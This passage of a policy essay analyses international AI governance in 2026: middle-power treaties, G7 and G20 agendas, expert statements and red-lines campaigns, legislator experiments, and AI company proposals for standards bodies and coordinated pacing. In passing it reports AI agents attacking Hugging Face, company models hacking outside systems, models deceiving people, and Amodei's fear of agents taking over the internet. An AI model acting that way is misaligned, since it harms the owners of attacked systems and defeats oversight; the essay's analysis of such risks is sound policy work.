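Going ahead with willing governments also avoids the veto and gives negotiators experience with a text that others can join later. Canada took this approach with landmines. In October 1996 it invited willing governments to write a ban, and 122 states signed one in December 1997, without the United States, China or Russia. The treaty greatly reduced the use of mines, but it turned out to depend on its members feeling safe. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave,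 citing the threat from Russia.

The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 is a less encouraging precedent. No state with nuclear weapons has joined it, so its members gave up weapons they did not have. Most middle powers would be in the same position if they promised not to build dangerous frontier models. A promise to restrict what companies sell in their countries has more substance, because they have the power to do that.

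Opponents of going ahead warn that companies can hold products back and that the United States can retaliate. Apple and Meta held back some AI features in Europe in 2024, and both blamed European rules. Governments that worry about falling behind will quickly feel the loss. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If a few countries abandon a rule under pressure, the rest might be worse off than if they had never tried it.

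The middle powers also disagree on what they want. At the General Assembly, Macron called for the ability to audit AI models independently, but also said France intended to take part in the race to build them. Lula, Brazil's president, attacked technology companies for running "a race with no ethical boundaries". Lee Jae Myung, the South Korean president, was more concerned that some countries would miss the benefits, and promised a global AI hub. A coalition of these three countries could probably agree to report incidents and share tests, but would have more trouble agreeing to slow AI development.

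On balance, middle powers have a good case for going ahead with rules on incident reports, testing and conditions of sale, provided that enough large markets join before the rules take effect. The case for limits on development is weak, because the states that could break such a limit would be outside the agreement. A middle-power agreement might also make the United States less likely to sign later if Washington sees it as an attempt to govern American companies from abroad. Negotiators can reduce that risk by writing a text the United States could join without changing its laws, but such a text would do little to restrain the companies.

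### The hosts in 2027

Because hosts choose the themes, a campaign should look at who holds each presidency next. The United States takes over the G7 from France in 2027, so the G7, whose leaders met at Évian in June 2026, will probably be a harder place to raise new AI institutions. Britain takes over the G20 from the United States. Switzerland will host the AI summit, and the Global Dialogue moves to New York under a new secretary-general.

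The British presidency may be the best of these openings. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Britain helped to start the summit series, although its refusal to sign in Paris suggests some caution. British sherpas will collect ideas soon after Miami. A proposal on incident reporting that had no chance under the American presidency could then at least get onto the agenda, where the United States would have to oppose it or let it through.

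## Writing expert documents that leaders act on

British sherpas will receive far more advice on AI for the 2027 G20 than they can read. Much of it will come in agenda-setting documents such as open letters, policy briefs and scientific reports. Whether a leader acts on one depends partly on events outside the writers' control, and partly on the kind of document they choose, who delivers it and what they do afterwards.

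### Four kinds of document

A short public statement shows that authorities on a subject think it deserves attention. The best-known one on AI is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The Center explained that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. Common knowledge exists when people hold a view and also know that others hold it, so a minister who worries about AI can speak up without seeming eccentric. A statement like this reaches leaders through the press, without a meeting, but it gives an official who is persuaded by it no specific proposal to put to a leader for a decision.

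A detailed policy brief does give the official something to propose. *T7 Canada Communiqué* (2025) describes how briefs from Think 7, the network of think tanks that advises the G7, reached the Canadian presidency that year. The network asked for ideas from around the world and received hundreds, which led to about 20 briefs on four themes. Before the Kananaskis summit, the chairs of four task forces combined recommendations from the briefs into one communiqué for the presidency. At most about one idea in ten became a brief, and the chairs then had to select a brief's recommendations before a sherpa saw any of them.

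None of the technology task force's three recommendations dealt with the most serious risks of AI, although the communiqué's preamble warned that automated AI research could bring "new global-scale risks". One was for the G7 to build a shared knowledge base on competition in AI markets, and the other two were about quantum technology. Schiff found that broad statements about ethics in the American strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 also often failed to become specific policies. Schiff suggests that the available remedies were not technically feasible or clashed with officials' values, and that agencies had limited powers. A brief on frontier AI therefore has to include a remedy that a particular ministry could carry out.

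A scientific assessment commissioned by governments gives officials from different countries a common account of the evidence. Governments usually nominate some of the people involved, so they can't easily dismiss the result. However, an assessment takes months or years and normally avoids recommending a policy.

Model wording for speeches and communiqués is the least visible kind of expert document. In 2024, when many countries were holding elections, the London campaign group ControlAI published instructions for getting such wording adopted. It wanted politicians to commit to treating superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human abilities, as a catastrophic and extinction threat. Heads of state and technology ministers could say this in their next speech, and candidates could put it in their manifestos. Sherpas could propose it while negotiating a communiqué, and policy officials and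 political aides could recommend it to their ministers. Civil society groups and citizens would write to their head of state. ControlAI argued that public commitments by leaders give later work a shared starting point and establish the danger as a matter of global security.

These instructions are realistic about who writes leaders' statements, but they would be more useful if they included finished text, because a sherpa late in a negotiation can copy a sentence more easily than compose one. On incident reporting, for example, a campaign could offer "We will notify one another of serious AI incidents within 24 hours." It could also bring a weaker fallback that still sets a date, such as "We will agree by June 2027 how to notify one another of serious AI incidents." Without a fallback, negotiators who find the first sentence too strong will write their own weaker version, probably without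 a date.

### The messenger and the follow-up in 1939

The physicist Leo Szilárd drafted most of the letter that Albert Einstein signed to President Franklin Roosevelt on 2 August 1939. It warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Its requests were modest: a trusted person to link the government with the physicists, help paying for experiments, and attention to the uranium supply. Few people outside physics had heard of Szilárd, but Einstein's name gave the president a reason to read the letter. It still did not reach Roosevelt until October, when Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew him, took it to the White House and explained it in person.

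Roosevelt set up a committee within days, but at first it approved only $6,000 for experiments. Szilárd and Sachs kept pressing, and Einstein signed further letters in 1940. Roosevelt approved a much larger programme in October 1941, after a British report explained in technical detail why a bomb was feasible. Einstein's fame had helped secure a hearing and the committee, and the follow-up had kept the proposal under discussion, but the technical report probably did more to bring about the larger programme. By then Europe had also been at war for two years, which would have made any president more receptive.

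### How to tell whether a document made a difference

Campaigns have good reason to claim credit for whatever a government does after they publish. Four checks make such claims easier to judge:

1. Put the events in order. The date that matters is when officials began working on the decision, which may be months before a leader announced it.
2. Compare the wording. Look for a phrase that appears in both the document and the government's text, then find out how common the phrase already was.
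3. Look for testimony from officials in speeches, interviews, memoirs and released emails. The person who made the decision is a better witness than the campaigner who wanted it. But politicians also like to credit famous scientists for choices they made for other reasons.
4. Estimate what would have happened anyway. List the other causes at work, and look for governments that received the same document and did nothing.

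Shared wording can be strong or weak evidence that a document influenced a speech, depending on how often the wording would appear anyway. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 25% chance that the document influenced the speech. If a stock phrase would appear in 80% of speeches that the document influenced and 40% of those it did not, finding the phrase raises the probability only to 40%. If a copied sentence would appear in 10% of influenced speeches and 0.1% of the others, finding it raises the probability from 25% to 97%. These figures are invented, but in real cases too, a copied sentence is usually much stronger evidence than a stock phrase. Even so, it shows only that a speechwriter used the document, and the policy may already have been settled.

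The Think 7 communiqué shows why the last check matters. In May 2025 Think 7 asked for a G7 contact group on quantum supply chains, and in June the leaders agreed to set up a working group on quantum technologies. The two ideas are similar, but Canada had already made AI and quantum technology a priority of its presidency, so its officials were probably planning something similar before Think 7 made its request.

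### One sentence about extinction

The 2023 statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but no leaders from Meta did. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution given that pranksters had added false names to another open letter two months earlier.

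That earlier letter, from the Future of Life Institute, asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and none of the leading ones did. The extinction statement asked no company or government to do anything specific, so few people had a reason to refuse to sign it.

Some of the government action that people associate with the statement began before it. In April 2023 the British government announced funding for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of the same three companies, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. He announced the Bletchley Park summit on 7 June, only eight days after the statement, so officials had probably discussed a summit already.

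Leaders' use of the wording is much better evidence. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament that September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech in October, a few days before the summit. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley warned of possible "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction.

The statement gave leaders words to use. It may also have helped make catastrophic risk the summit's main subject, but some signatories had also argued for this directly to Sunak, and nobody can now separate the effects of the two. There is little reason to think the summit depended on the statement. Every government could read it, but only Britain responded by holding a leaders' summit, which suggests that a willing prime minister mattered at least as much as the text.

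### The campaign for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for much more, urging governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage the campaign, which they launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), presented the call as reaching beyond AI scientists to figures in economics, human rights and diplomacy.

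More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to the campaign. The signatories include 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals, as did several leading Chinese scientists. The campaign did not endorse any particular red line and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

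Along with its request, the campaign published a plan for achieving it, which few public appeals do. Under the plan, a group of willing countries would raise red lines in the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of large emerging economies. The UN's new scientific panel would publish a brief on which lines were clear and verifiable. States would endorse a first set at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and the Global Dialogue in Geneva would refine it in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them.

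The timetable was too tight from the start. The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members only on 12 February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, so they could not have laid the groundwork for it. Even if every step had succeeded, governments would have been starting negotiations in December 2026, the public appeal's deadline for finishing them.

The campaign reports contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries and six workshops in five countries within six months. It says that the same six areas came up independently at every workshop:

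- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This is useful to a negotiator, but the convergence may be weaker than it looks, because the same organisers ran the whole campaign and most of these subjects were already familiar.

In the same account of events since the launch, the campaign mentions that political leaders, including Pope Francis, had voiced support for binding international guardrails. Pope Francis died in April 2025, five months before the launch, so the campaign cannot have caused his support.

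The closest match to the campaign's request came on 7 September 2026, when Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called on governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification of AI safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). He addressed the governments that host AI companies or take part in their supply chains, and said he would write to the companies as well. His combination of red lines and independent verification is close to the campaign's own. But "red lines" was a common phrase in AI policy well before 2025, and the attack on Hugging Face had become public less than two months before he spoke. Türk may have drawn his proposals from the campaign but spoken out because of the summer's incidents.

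After leaders issued the September Call, the organisers welcomed it and asked for more. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, until it can be done safely. It also called for access for independent auditors, an authority with power to enforce rules, and immediate negotiations on international thresholds. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, a small fraction of the support for the original appeal. The new statement was only four days old, but it was also far more specific, and each added demand gives potential signatories another reason to decline.

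By early December 2026, governments had issued political declarations but had not agreed on enforceable red lines. The campaign probably helped keep the idea in circulation and prepared officials to discuss it. The evidence that it changed any government's decision is weak, and governments will almost certainly miss the original deadline.

### Assessments that governments commission

Thirty countries that attended the Bletchley summit in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report to inform their later discussions. The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Bengio led a group of 96 experts. Thirty countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. When choosing sources, they considered peer review as well as each source's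 originality, impact and openness about its methods and opposing views.

The first edition divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It treated some harms as established, including scams, biased results and non-consensual sexual images. The evidence on others, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control, was partial, and experts disagreed about them. The report also described an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove useless, but if governments wait for clear evidence, it may be too late to act effectively. This is close to the problem Collingridge identified in controlling technology. The experts did not try to settle the question for governments.

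The report has had little visible effect on leaders or the texts they sign. It came out when sherpas would already have settled most of the Paris text, although government nominees had seen drafts and an interim version had appeared in May 2024. The Paris summit still moved away from safety. A second edition followed on 3 February 2026, again shortly before a summit, and this time the American government withheld its support. The report has probably been more useful to officials and safety institutes, who need a common reference, than to leaders, which would still be a reasonable success for an assessment.

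Documents suggest that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI grew out of the UN's own advisory process, not the International AI Safety Report, although Bengio co-chairs the panel and it came soon after the report's first full edition. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the direct product of a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body. That body published its final report in September 2024, four months before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which provided the panel's mandate, that same September, and the General Assembly established the panel by resolution in August 2025. Work on the safety report may still have shown that such an assessment was possible.

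Among these cases, the advisory body's recommendation led most clearly to government action. It proposed a specific institution, which governments created within a year through a series of public decisions. But the advisory body had help that outsiders with an equally good brief lack, because the Secretary-General had appointed it and his staff could carry its proposal into the negotiations.

The panel has 40 members, who serve until February 2029 and issue an annual report. The United States requested a vote on their appointment, objecting that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Uruguay's representative, speaking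 for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote on such a matter.

In June 2026 the panel warned of catastrophic harm from AI systems acting on their own or being misused, according to UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*. It added that the technology was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the panel's concerns in Geneva the next month. Both had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, so leaders who hear the same warning from a campaign, a report and a UN panel should not count it as three independent opinions. However, 39 other people had to accept what Bengio helped to write for the panel.

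### Experiments with legislators

None of these cases has a comparison group, so we can't tell from them what a leader would have done without the document. A randomised experiment could show this, but researchers are unlikely to run one on presidents.

The nearest evidence on AI comes from the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. In late 2021, in partnership with an AI think tank, they emailed the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 in total. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes the work, and *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives a shorter account.

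Schiff and Schiff wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two, as a control, gave only the think tank's background and a link to its website. In each pair, one version was about technological competition and the other was about ethics. The competition story described the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story described Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error. Every email also invited the recipient to a webinar for legislators in December. Schiff and Schiff had registered their design in advance, and they measured engagement by clicks on the links and by webinar registration and attendance.

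Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff were surprised that stories worked as well as expert information in such a technical field, but they do not conclude that stories worked better. These are relative increases, so the gap between them is small in practice. If 10% of the control offices had engaged, the rates would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories. With about 2,400 offices in each group, that is a difference of roughly 15 offices, which chance could easily produce.

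The ethical version did as well as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislators engaged more in states whose legislatures had more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

Other experiments had similar findings on stories and went somewhat further on expertise. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use, each involving 5,946 to 11,212 emails to federal and state policymakers. The team chose recipients who had already championed the subject, so the trials provide little evidence about persuading the uninterested.

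Adam Zelizer measured lawmakers' positions on bills rather than their clicks. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he describes briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature in person. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four of them, chosen at random. He could then compare the same person's positions on bills with and without a briefing, across about 300 legislator-bill pairs with one and 900 without. The interviewer presents the study as an optimistic account of lawmakers, but Zelizer was working for a caucus of legislators, and they had reason to trust him.

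These results are weak evidence about national leaders. A click shows that someone in an office, possibly an assistant, was briefly curious. Presidents do not read unsolicited email, and a proposal reaches them only after several officials have approved it. Schiff and Schiff also ran their study a year before ChatGPT appeared, when AI was new to most legislators. Leaders in 2026 hear about AI constantly, so one more message probably has less effect. On the other hand, leaders' offices have large staffs, and in the states larger staffs were associated with higher engagement.

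The experiments give no reason to choose between a story and a fact sheet, so a document for a leader's office can open with one well-documented incident and attach the technical evidence. An adviser can then repeat the incident to the leader, and specialists can check the evidence.

### Whether officials follow the public's attention

Some campaigns address the public first and hope that politicians will follow. Schiff (2024) tested this idea in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, using 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the AI hashtag, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to identify messages about innovation, ethics or international competition.

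The main analysis tested whether Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public or the newspaper paid more attention to AI, after allowing for trends in the data. The table shows how much Congress's weekly posts about AI rose when the public's or the newspaper's attention rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05.

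| Subject | Rise with public attention | p-value | Rise with newspaper attention | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 22.4% | 0.003 | 13.1% | 0.024 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 | 18.0% | 0.012 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 | 13.6% | 0.079 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 | 3.7% | 0.736 |

Congress had hardly any effect on the public in return, about 2%. A second analysis, which followed all three groups together and looked at the two previous weeks, produced broadly similar results. Public attention accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention.

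Schiff thought the public might have special influence on ethics, where it has the most at stake, but did not find this. A moderate effect would be hard to detect, though, because Congress posted about AI ethics only about twice a week on average. The share of Congress's AI posts that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than the public must have driven most of the rise in Congress, perhaps academics, advocacy groups or journalists, but Schiff did not measure academics and advocacy groups separately.

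Schiff warns against reading the results as cause and effect, since an outside event could have prompted both the public and Congress to post. People who used the AI hashtag also differed from the general public, and posting does not commit a politician to any action. For a campaign aimed at leaders, the study offers modest evidence that public attention can draw politicians' attention to AI in general, but little evidence that the public can direct them to a particular danger.

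### Two objections to expert warnings

Critics often complain that short statements hide disagreement. Signatories of the 2023 sentence included company heads who went on building more powerful systems and scientists who wanted to slow that work down. They agreed that the risk of extinction was worth reducing, but not on how likely extinction was or what governments should do. A leader who sees hundreds of names may assume that all of those people support whatever remedy the organisers propose next. The Global Call for AI Red Lines acknowledges part of the problem by warning that its answers to common questions may not reflect every signatory's views.

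Defenders can reply that the statement was meant to make a subject acceptable to discuss, not to claim agreement on remedies, and that a longer text would have lost the signatures that achieved this. That is a fair defence of the statement alone, but it fails when an organiser uses the same names to support a particular treaty. An assessment has more room to show where experts differ, as the International AI Safety Report did on biological attacks and loss of control. A campaign could do something similar by attaching a page to its statement that lists the measures most signatories support and those that divide them. Recent open letters have become somewhat more specific, including *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of AI companies addressed to the US government in July 2026.

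Other critics say that warnings about future catastrophe draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and rights groups, complained to Sunak that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had answered this kind of criticism when the extinction statement appeared. He said that governments must deal with present harms such as misinformation and also prepare for later ones, something they had failed to do before COVID-19.

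Warnings about AI catastrophe don't seem to crowd out concern about immediate harms, at least among the public. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in survey experiments published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case.

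Leaders are in a different position, because a summit has a fixed number of hours and a communiqué has room for only a few commitments. Time spent discussing loss of control leaves less for present harms such as wrongful arrests. The UN's meeting in Geneva covered both kinds of harm. Bengio spoke about models that deceive people, Ressa about a 14-year-old boy who died after months of conversations with a chatbot, and Guterres about a pledge on child safety. But the meeting lasted two days and committed governments to nothing, so nobody had to choose between them. In a shorter negotiation, a campaign can reduce the conflict by asking for measures that address both. For example, a duty to report serious incidents could cover a chatbot that endangers children as well as a model that breaks into a foreign network.

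## Judging proposals that come from AI companies

Leaders invite AI executives in, so the executives seldom need an open letter to reach them. Since June 2026 executives have had lunch with G7 leaders, appeared before the UN Security Council and signed the Paris Declaration for their companies. Often only a frontier company itself knows what its unreleased models can do. If a president persuades its chief executive to hold back a model, the delay can start the same day, whereas a law takes months at best.

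Relying on them is risky for much the same reasons. The company chooses which facts to share, and it may stand to gain or lose a fortune depending on how the leader responds. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The same week, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An executive in that position may be sincere, but a leader still needs some way to judge the advice.

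### The lunch at Évian

The G7 summit at Évian ended on 17 June with a working lunch on AI. The theme was "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence", according to the G7 Information Centre's *List of business leaders* (2026), so the organisers took deployment for granted. Their list of expected leaders covered the G7, the European Union, Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea, Qatar, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, but not China.

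About a dozen technology executives joined them. Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Macron sat between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Meta and several smaller developers, including France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, also sent people.

The lunch was private. Most of what outsiders know comes from an anonymous source who spoke to CNBC and from a briefing that OpenAI gave reporters, both of which PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) summarises. The three best-known executives asked for different things:

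| Executive | What he asked for |
|---|---|
| Amodei | A US-led coalition without China, covering access to frontier models, trade in chips and components, and the risks of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence |
| Hassabis | A US-led standards body that works closely with other democracies |
| Altman | An international forum that sets accepted standards for testing, analyses risks impartially and gives countries a place to cooperate |

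Amodei's coalition would decide who gets the technology as well as how to make it safe, and PYMNTS compared the idea to a NATO for AI. Altman's forum sounds closer to the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. The quoted request doesn't require American leadership or exclude China. Altman also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

Asking for American leadership was awkward that week, because days earlier the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most powerful models. European governments were already worried about an American "kill switch", and *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) described growing calls for Europe to depend less on American technology. A coalition that controls access to models would protect its members against outsiders but would do little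 to protect a European member against Washington.

The leaders made no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. CNBC's sources said Carney agreed the United States could take a lead role on standards, though he declined to comment publicly. The executives did get the leaders to discuss a standards body, and Hassabis published a full version of the proposal within a month.

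### Accepting the offer with conditions

Two weeks after the lunch, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called the companies' proposal self-serving but worth accepting with two changes. Governments and civil society would have to help write the standards, with governments overseeing the process, and the standards would have to be enforceable. Otherwise, Brookings argued, companies would get the uniform rules they wanted while governments only appeared to act.

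Its best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. The task force blacklists countries that do not comply, and banks elsewhere then become wary of dealing with them. This works on most countries because they need access to American and European banks. It would work less well for frontier AI because the country that most needs to comply is the United States, and the other G7 members have no comparable leverage over it.

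The Brookings commentary also focused mainly on competition. Its standards would cover whether AI companies let other developers connect to their systems and whether smaller firms can get computing power, with audits of the companies' conduct. Those rules might help a start-up but would not stop a model from breaking into a foreign network, so a leader who adopts the two conditions still has to specify which dangers the standard covers. Google and Meta give unrestricted donations to Brookings, which states that donations don't influence its authors. The commentary asked for more than either company had offered.

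### Hassabis's standards body

In July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create an organisation for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

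Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire leading researchers and pay for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

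Companies would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough, though Hassabis did not specify who would make that judgment.

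The voluntary stage would add very little to what companies were already being asked to do. In his June order, Trump had invited them to share models up to 30 days before release, which could mean only one day before. The body would add skilled reviewers, whom governments have found hard to pay for.

FINRA's power comes from law. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. Its funding is spread across about 3,000 firms, so no single firm can threaten its budget. A standards body for AI might depend on half a dozen companies, and any one of them could seriously damage it by withholding its fee or its model. Congress could prevent this with a compulsory fee, but that would require a law from the start.

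A watchdog close to its industry can miss a great deal, even with legal powers. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm but never uncovered his fraud. Madoff had helped run the predecessor, although FINRA said the part of his business where the fraud took place was outside its authority. Hassabis anticipates one version of this problem. Companies would help develop the first tests and could then train models to pass them, so he wants the body to write its own secret tests later.

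A larger gap in the proposal is that the review would miss accidents during internal tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A capability threshold that applies only at release has the same gap.

Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and several technology investors praised the idea. Praise from companies the body would supervise may mean that the plan is practical, or that they don't expect it to burden them much. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said his talks with the administration had been very positive and that he hoped to see the body working before the end of the year.

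Amodei wanted a stricter plan. In June he had called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His model was the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the two plans and noted that his would let a federal agency block releases from its first day. Both men wanted the United States to set the terms, and neither wanted rules for ordinary AI products.

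### The employees' letter and the problem of going first

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to slow automated AI development. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* made tentative proposals for American rules.

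The request is narrower than the title suggests. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development, but did not ask them to slow it now. The AI Daily Brief pointed out that they signed as individuals, so the letter did not commit their employers to anything.

AI companies argue that governments should be involved because no company can slow down alone without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below are the first company's payoffs, and the second company's position is the same.

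| First company | If the second slows | If the second races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4 | 1 |

The first company gets one more point by racing than by slowing down, whatever the second does. The same is true for the second, so both race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 3 points each would get if both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking it.

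An agreement works only if those who break it can expect to lose more than they gain. If inspectors detect a violation with probability *p* and the penalty is *F* points, slowing down becomes the better choice when *p* × *F* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 2 points. If they catch one in ten, it has to be more than 10, which a government may not be willing to impose on its leading AI company. Better inspection is therefore worth paying for even when the penalties are already severe.

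Anthropic had made a similar argument in June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company wanted coordination that would let companies verify that their rivals had slowed down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing.

The argument is sound within limits, but it is also convenient for the companies, because each can keep racing while asking someone else to stop the race. A company can take some precautions alone without giving competitors much advantage, such as isolating its test machines properly and reporting intrusions promptly. The summer's incidents suggest that several companies had neglected such measures.

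### Amodei's two essays on pacing

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out a plan for slowing down and gave two reasons for it. First, AI had become good enough at building its successors that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective and had done little damage only because they were not capable of more. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

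Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models can deceive people and attack networks, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent such behavior. Supporters of the 2023 pause letter might answer that governments could have used the time to build institutions, however weak the models were.

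The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
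3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. After the banking crash, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its supervision, which found in 2009 that examiners had often become too deferential to the banks where they worked. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to keep its access may be even more deferential. It would help if evaluators could publish without the company's consent and if someone other than the company paid them.

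The second step raises a legal problem because American antitrust law normally prohibits competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. The companies would therefore need the government's permission. There are good safety reasons to grant it, but a cartel would ask for the same permission. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A narrow exemption could cover shared safety tests and agreed waiting periods, but not agreements about prices or customers.

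Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other AI chiefs quickly supported the call for a slowdown. Downes was not convinced that the measures would address the danger. In a letter published earlier that month by the New York State Assembly (2026), the politicians who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws had also called on the leading companies to work together to remove the risk of a catastrophe.

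#### The proposed wait

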